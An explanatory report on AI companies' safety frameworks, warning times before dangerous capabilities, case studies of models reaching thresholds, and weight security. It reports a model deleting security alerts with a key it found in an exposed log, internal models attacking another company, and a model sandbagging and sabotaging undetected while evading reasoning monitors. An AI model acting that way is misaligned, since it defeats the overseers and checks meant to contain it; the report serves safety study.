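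OpenAI's High level for cyberattack includes a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Google has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to severe harm. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattack.

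These thresholds are all descriptions, so companies have to translate them into test scores. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. These scores roughly mark the danger point itself rather than giving an alarm some distance below it. Senior staff then weigh all the evidence before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

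The thresholds for automated AI research have a particular timing problem, because companies define them partly by how much progress has already sped up. Google's first level is a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the rate of progress, if AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady rate would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

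By the time anyone can observe such an acceleration, it has already shortened the company's warning. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, includes completing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as in four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have gone through about three generations of models before it meets the condition. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also has a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that too is a very late sign. Anthropic counts an acceleration that it expects as well as one it has observed. It concedes in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding protections attached, but it has not yet added any.

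### How companies set the margin

Anthropic's original policy had the clearest margin. It called for the alarm to sound while the company was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability. Together, this buffer and the test interval give the number of months the company would have to decide what to do and build protections.

| Rules | Left for deciding and building at 10x a year | At 100x a year |
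|---|---|---|
| 6x margin, tests every 4x or 3 months | 6.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 6x margin, tests every 4x or 6 months | 3.3 months | 1.1 months |

The company in the earlier example needs seven months, one to decide and six to build. The original rules would have given it slightly less time than that, even at the slower rate.

Anthropic's 2024 review found that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not reliably predict how a model would perform after that much further scaling. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later. The new policy dropped the number and called for an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold,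 with informal estimates of how much the model would improve with further work.

In practice, "sufficiently far" led to a different kind of margin, in which a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. OpenAI has also done this and calls it an example of a safety margin. In August 2026, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

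The size of this margin depends on how uncertain the tests are. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval extended to 66 hours. A company that had set a threshold at 66 hours and acted as soon as the interval reached it would have acted about 2.5 doublings early, which is 17 months at the slower rate of progress and 9 months at the faster one. Less precise tests make the company act earlier, which is sensible for a safety rule, but this also means that more precise tests would reduce the warning unless the company added an explicit margin.

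However, an alarm is a signal to start preparing, whereas a company that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold must treat it as crossed. The company then needs the protections immediately, and has to hold the model back if they aren't ready. The rule also gets harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out that it had increasingly depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

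OpenAI's two levels can give earlier notice, because a model that reaches High warns that Critical may follow. In AI research, a model at High is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant, and OpenAI says it must by then have made significant progress on the protections it will need at Critical. It also promises to start work on protections when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. But OpenAI doesn't say how far apart High and Critical are, so nobody can calculate how long the warning should last.

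High has dangers and required protections of its own, and OpenAI used to have levels below it. In Version 2, OpenAI removed "Low" and "Medium", saying they played no part in how the framework operated. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of severe harm. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to dropping persuasion, arguing that a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems". The same objection applies to removing the lower levels. A company may not need new protections when a model reaches Medium, but knowing when that happened helps it estimate how soon a model will reach High.

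The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought back a lower tier, below the equivalents of High and Critical. It also covers smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses almost the same words as High, so the lower figure for harm has not changed the level of capability that sets off the alarm.

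Google's alert thresholds come closest to a real alarm. They are supposed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and they can draw on expert judgement as well as test results. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. In April 2026 Google also added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that begin sooner. One covers weapons assistance that could cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. These levels have their own protections, and reaching one may give Google some notice of the more severe dangers.

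The definition of an alert threshold, though, only requires a margin wide enough to last until the next assessment, while the timing condition also requires time to decide and build. In the earlier example, with six months between assessments and seven months of further work, a margin that meets the definition could be seven months too short.

| What the margin has to cover | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
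|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next assessment (6 months) | 0.9 doublings, or 1.8x | 1.7 doublings, or 3.2x |
| Wait, decision and building (13 months) | 1.9 doublings, or 3.6x | 3.6 doublings, or 12x |

Google may leave more room than its definition requires, and it often applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. But the six months in this table is an assumption, because the timing of Google's assessments depends on releases and material changes rather than a fixed schedule. This makes it hard to decide how large a buffer must be to last until the next assessment.

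Google can also change the buffer. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also adjust them after an alert if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when the first threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also do it just to avoid further alerts. Outsiders can't use the framework to tell which reason applies, because it doesn't give the size of the buffer. OpenAI's newer document has the same problem, since it doesn't say how large its "appropriate safety margins" are.

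### Do the warning signs come early enough?

Developers who set an alarm below a threshold assume that a model will show weaker, related abilities, called precursors, before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including this one. To forecast danger from precursors, a developer must identify abilities that a model needs for the dangerous task and have tests good enough to reveal them. Those abilities must also appear early enough to leave time for a response. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions behind their tests.

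Precursors exist, but a company has to choose the right one beforehand. In Go, a 5-dan rating would have given years of warning. A first win against a professional would have given only months, even though it looks like a better alarm because it is closer to the final goal.

A precursor can also come too early to be useful. On the scale that includes questions about weapons-related science, models have scored above every human group since 2023. An alarm based on those questions would have gone off three years ago and given no further information since. Companies need several alarms at different distances from the danger point so they can track a model's progress toward it.

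Some dangers have more than one precursor because a model can reach them by more than one route. A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for biology either by helping an expert invent a new threat or by running laboratory equipment without human help. The first depends on scientific insight and the second on reliable control of tools. A company that watched only the quality of the model's advice could miss progress towards the second. A model can also reach the Critical level for cyberattack in two ways, by finding unknown flaws or by planning new kinds of operation.

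A precursor can also improve suddenly. The sudden gains in the small Pythia models show that a model just before a jump can get almost the same test result as one far from it. Those gains came on simple tasks, though, so a complicated skill such as designing a weapon may not arrive in the same way.

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a company doesn't need to know exactly how far a precursor comes before the danger if it leaves a conservative margin, setting the alarm very low and treating every serious doubt as a reason to act. The margin is justified because a missed alarm could be catastrophic, while a false one wastes some effort. This is a good reply for capabilities that grow steadily at an uncertain speed.

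The margins do need to be large. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 100 hours and the company needs 13 months in all. If horizons double every 7 months, the alarm should be set at about 28 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it should be set at about 8. Claude Opus 4.6 would have set off the 8-hour alarm early in 2026, but by November public models had reached only 27 hours. A company that had kept the 28-hour alarm would therefore have had no warning yet, and at the faster rate it would have less than seven months before models reached 100 hours.

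A wide margin between the alarm and the danger point helps much less when the danger has no measurable precursor, or none the company has thought of. Lowering the alarm on a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong skill. In those cases the company has to rely on testing the finished model and keeping it out of use until the results are in. Current frameworks require this more firmly for customers' use than for the company's own.

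## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each added protections because a model had come close to a danger threshold or to an alarm level below one. In most cases the company acted because it was unsure whether the model was dangerous, so nobody can say when a model became dangerous. Warning time therefore has to be measured from the first alarm to the day the company began treating a model as dangerous, or to the model's release if that day is unknown.

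### Weapons assistance at Anthropic

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2, a set of basic protections such as training models to refuse dangerous requests. Its framework required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that reached the framework's lower threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under ASL-3, the model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the company must protect the model's weights from sophisticated attackers other than governments.

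The last model Anthropic judged to be below this threshold was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and that Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the ASL-3 protections even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to have to revise them.

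Anthropic announced the next model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on tasks such as acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic still had not established whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and said it might remove them if it didn't. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

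Anthropic also found that judging a model takes longer the closer it is to a threshold, so the decision delay in the timing condition grows when the least time is left. Acting while it is still uncertain whether a model has crossed the threshold avoids most of that delay.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had worked on them for more than the three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. In 2024 the company was already paying outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and its researchers described the classifier method in January 2025. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered rewards for breaking them. Outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic worked out fixes.

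The first version had gaps. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold includes three other kinds. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, but it described one of the most important as preliminary. That control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic activated the security standard as part of the launch, which is late for a protection against theft. Some controls were probably running earlier, but outsiders can't tell which.

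For misuse by customers, this case went much as Karnofsky's scheme intended. The warning came about three months ahead, Anthropic acted on it, and the protections were in place when customers got the model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company had to delay Opus 4 to do so.

### Weapons assistance at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI warned publicly later, on 18 June 2025, that it expected coming models to reach its High level in biology. It judged that o3, released in April, was still below that level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. The company gave no date. About a month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*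 confirms that this was the first model it treated as High in biology.

A month would have been too short to build the protections from nothing, but OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that early versions were already running on o3 and other models that did not require them. OpenAI had trained these models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions. Automated monitors blocked suspicious answers, and people reviewed some cases. Running the system on weaker models gave OpenAI a chance to fix problems in the human reviews before a High model depended on them. The protections seem to have been ready when ChatGPT agent came out, and there is no sign that OpenAI had to delay the release for them.

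OpenAI is still not certain that its models have reached High in biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests, though two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might yet change its conclusion, so a company that required proof before acting would by then have been waiting for 14 months.

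OpenAI has also begun preparing for the Critical level in biology. It is developing four attack scenarios and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. Astra passed none of OpenAI's four current tests for that level. In one, models predict which variants of a virus's outer shell will package properly. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600 and nearly the same as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. On this test, at least, there is no sign of a sudden approach to Critical.

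In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on each problem, had reached the company's alarm level for weapons assistance. Google released the model with extra protections as a precaution. The alarm could give Google time to prepare for its next model, but the protections for Deep Think had to be nearly ready by then because Google was about to release it. It is unknown when Google's staff first saw the result or how long they had been building the protections.

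### Cyberattack at OpenAI: the High level

OpenAI's path to the High level in cyberattack is easier to follow, because the company published several sets of test results along the way. The most striking change was in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a program or computer to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76 percent in November. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained the newer model to keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. OpenAI partly credited this ability for the next coding model's strong result on the same kind of test.

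OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gave the first warning on 18 November. It placed the model below the High threshold but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". On 10 December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin attributed the warning mainly to models' ability to work for long periods. He added that any defended network would catch attacks that rely on this ability "pretty easily".

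Eight days after that warning came GPT-5.2-Codex, the last coding model that OpenAI judged to be below High. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026.

| Model | Date | Capture-the-flag | Simulated networks beaten | OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% | No comparable figure | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | 76% | 9 of 15 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Highest so far | 8 of 15 | Below High |
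| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |

OpenAI tested for three skills that past attackers had needed to cause severe harm: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. Each test had a pass mark, which OpenAI called a canary threshold. Passing all three is necessary for High but does not prove that a model has reached it, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

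OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High but acknowledged having no definitive evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

Capture-the-flag scores had given the most dramatic warning, but they did not help with the final decision because they were the same for the last model below High and the first one OpenAI treated as High. The consistency score rose only from 87 to 90 percent. The big change was in the simulated networks, although GPT-5.2-Codex had earlier done slightly worse there than its predecessor. Anyone who followed only the simulated network results would have thought in December that progress had stalled. OpenAI avoided that mistake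 by assuming that any new model might be High, whatever the trend in a particular test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the product of an intensive, "months-long" effort. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages, and kept a record of each account's violations. Users who often needed the riskier abilities had to prove their identity through a new trusted-access programme. In December OpenAI was still deciding which abilities to restrict this way, and it launched the programme 57 days later. Some of the other safeguards dated from an earlier coding model, GPT-5-Codex.

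This case has the best evidence that an alarm worked. The alarm came 79 days before the release, OpenAI acted on it, and the safeguards were in place by then. But 79 days is not long for a months-long effort, so the work done before the alarm probably mattered a great deal.

GPT-5.3-Codex was evidently also able to find weaknesses in the OpenAI test environment that was supposed to contain it. In one simulated network, the model set off security alerts that stopped it from finishing the task. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods, without success.

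### Cyberattack at OpenAI: the Critical level

In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, models in its internal tests attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its internal security in response, shortly before the first evidence appeared that another model, Astra, might be Critical. Its responses to the attack and to the Astra evidence overlapped, so it is easy to credit the safety framework with delays that the attack caused.

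| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| July to August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical |
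| 3 September | It releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's staff reached their conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. OpenAI then paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

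According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause in training was a response to the July incident. It affected some training for Astra and other models. OpenAI held back the large run for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter requirements for the systems used for such training, then restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Other training continued under the new controls, so OpenAI never stopped development altogether.

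OpenAI had little specific warning of Critical capability. The first results that worried it came only days before its decision, and GPT-5.6 Sol had still been at High. On an internal test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. The test gives no credit for partial progress, so it may exaggerate the difference, but Sol's result would have given little warning of how well Astra would do.

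The High rating in February was an earlier, more general warning, issued 183 days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. The company in the earlier example, which needs seven months, would have been about a month late.

Over those six months, OpenAI had strengthened its protections against misuse by customers with every launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyberattack. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

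The internal protections were much further behind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had not previously monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. It now required stronger isolation from the internet and its other systems. Automated monitors checked everything Astra did with tools, and were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's research tasks had not yet moved to the new systems.

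OpenAI also had to replace many of its tests. Models had become too good at two of those it had used for High. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws in a browser component, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from the following year that it had memorized. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, so it must have been gathering some of its evidence while deciding about Astra.

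The strongest evidence came from a laboratory test in which experts had Astra attack real, widely used software without their help. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual security features, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical, though an outside tester, Irregular, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

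OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating. OpenAI's rule allows a release at the Critical level if its leaders judge the safeguards sufficient, although Axios had described Critical in December as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Most users got a restricted version. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to add other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. The restriction also prevents some agencies and businesses from using Astra for legitimate security work, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

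The new safeguards have weaknesses. The monitors rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. But in a test based on the July incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56 percent of cases. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in such tests does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

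OpenAI waited before releasing Astra and before doing some of its own work with the model. The delay was at most 27 days because much of the protection for customers already existed and work on internal security had begun in July. If OpenAI had first thought about internal security on 7 August, it would probably have had to wait much longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to beat The Last Ones, instead of releasing it widely with its most dangerous abilities switched off. In June it released a safer version more widely, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

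Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattack, so no if-then commitment triggered this delay. The company chose to hold the model back for about two months, longer than OpenAI's wait for Astra. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a valuable model for safety, but weaker evidence about what a company will do when it wants to release a model and only its framework requires a delay.

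### Did the system work?

A supporter of if-then commitments can point out that every model in these cases reached the general public with stronger protections than its predecessors had. The companies acted while they were still uncertain, without waiting for proof. At OpenAI, the Critical threshold also interrupted internal work and made research slower and more expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described this as the same mechanism that had already worked for biology, but expressed doubt that it would hold under commercial pressure.

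A critic can reply that OpenAI built the most important new protections only after its models had caused harm. According to OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards already in customers' versions would have prevented the July incident, but the company wasn't using them internally. Eleven days after invoking the Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company also judged for itself whether its new safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

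The supporter is mostly right about customers, and the critic about internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic had practised protecting customers on weaker models, and each new version built on the last. OpenAI had no comparable practice with internal security, even though the February tests had shown a model exploiting mistakes in its test environment.

Even the successes are less reassuring about warning time than they look. The alarms came one to three months before the first three releases with stronger protections at Anthropic and OpenAI. The company in the earlier example, which starts work only after an alarm, would have been four to six months late each time. Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded because they had started work before their public alarms. Staff may also have had private warnings much earlier, which would mean the true warning times were longer.

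These cases are also a biased sample. They include only crossings that a company noticed and chose to announce, so a model that passed a threshold without triggering any test would be missing.

In the table below, warning time runs from the first known alarm to the decision, or to the release if the decision date is unknown. Response time runs from the same alarm until the protections for release were ready. For Critical, the alarm is the High rating in February. If the first worrying results from Astra are counted as the alarm instead, the warning lasted only a few days.

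| Case | Last model judged below | First known alarm | Warning time (days) | Response time (days) | Delay to release after the decision (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, ASL-3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Late February 2025 | About 90 | At most about 90, plus earlier work | Unknown |
| OpenAI, biology, High | o3 | 18 June 2025 | About 30 | At most about 30, plus earlier work | Unknown |
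| Google, weapons, alarm level | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, High | GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 November 2025 | 79 | At most 79, plus earlier work | Unknown |
| OpenAI, cyberattack, Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 February 2026 | 183 | At most 210 | At most 27 |
| Anthropic, Mythos, no formal threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 60, until the safer version |

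## What happens if protections cannot be ready in time?

OpenAI and Anthropic had safeguards ready for their customers partly because they had practised on weaker models, but they can't prepare every protection that way. Keeping a foreign intelligence service away from a model's weights may take new buildings, new hardware and specially vetted staff. Other protections, such as fixing software that a model could attack, depend on thousands of organisations that AI companies don't control.

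### Security that takes years

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked experts which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
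|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for all access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
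| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A company can reach SL2 largely with standard products and good habits, but the upper levels interfere with its work. At SL4 it can no longer trust general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it may have to set up its data centres differently. At SL5 security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

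RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It said some of the work could take years, but did not estimate how long each level would take. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

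More recent estimates put SL5 two to three years away. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people that she co-leads, wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. She informally estimated that most leading companies were then finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. She would have preferred to finish in one or two years, because AI might reach human level in less than two, and she thought the effort was already about three years late. A year later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which contains 43 requirements, gives a target of 2028 or 2029, still two or three years away. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan those years ahead.

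The buildings alone would be a large project. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined attack by a leading state. Nevo proposed that the US government run a feasibility study, then build small prototypes, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on the one before, which limits how much extra money after an alarm could shorten the work.

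No practical alarm can allow for a three-year response time. In the earlier example, the danger level is a 100-hour time horizon, tests are six months apart, and a decision takes one month.

| Response time | Alarm level if horizons double every 7 months | Alarm level if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 years | 85 minutes | 90 seconds |

A test showing that a model can do 90-second tasks is almost no help in predicting when it will become dangerous. A company has to start protections this slow based on a forecast, long before any dangerous-capability test gives it a reason to. RAND similarly advised organisations that need to climb several levels within a few years to find the slowest measures in the upper levels and start on those while still finishing the lower ones.

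Anthropic faced this problem under its old policy, whose higher thresholds for weapons and automated AI research seemed to require security against state-backed attackers. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw "a reasonable probability" of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

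The old policy also did little to speed up this work. Anthropic's goal for its ASL-3 protections against misuse was difficult but achievable, and people across the company worked on it urgently. Karnofsky found that the goals for the next level, ASL-4, were too "daunting and abstract" to have that effect. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope for more time. If-then commitments are supposed to make companies start early, but this one seems to have worked less well for the ASL-4 protections, which most needed an early start.

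This problem is harder for small developers. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes companies working at the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter, METR's policy director, that meeting the security requirements might mean halting all research and moving the whole team onto security. Painter thought that making advanced security cheaper for such companies would help greatly.

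Even if a company secures its model's weights, a thief who learns how the company trained the model may be able to build a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five security levels for this kind of training knowledge. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

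### How long outsiders have

Even if nobody steals a model, other developers will eventually build models with the same abilities. Some of them publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The developer can't withdraw it. From then on, protection depends on people outside AI companies. Software makers have to fix flaws, hospitals and utilities have to install the fixes, and public bodies have to prepare for the attacks that still succeed.

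Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of work adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and also blocks beneficial uses.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues for making the most of what she calls "adaptation buffers". An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible, according to a summary in *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Toner considers using these buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all.

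For cyberattacks, researchers have measured something close to this buffer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

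The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not use special techniques to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Cost adds little to the buffer, since a full attempt on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The lag estimate covers only cyberattacks, so outsiders may have a different amount of time to prepare for other threats, such as biological weapons.

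In July it was also unclear whether open-weight developers could match the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the lag between closed and open-weight models was broadly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so defenders had about five months from June before anyone could download a model of that strength. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag using Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability.

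The lag is longer for some skills than for others. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. But in tests on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the leading American models did so 20 times.

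One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so copied answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also give outsiders more time by slowing the spread of the skills they block.

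Five or six months is short compared with how long software fixes usually take. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, which used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. It also cites the break-in at LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in other software whose maker had published a fix more than two years earlier. In automated scans, about 40 percent of websites had known weaknesses. Big software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but many of their customers take years to install the fix. Nevo notes that defenders also adopt new AI tools more slowly than attackers do, because they need evaluations and approvals first.

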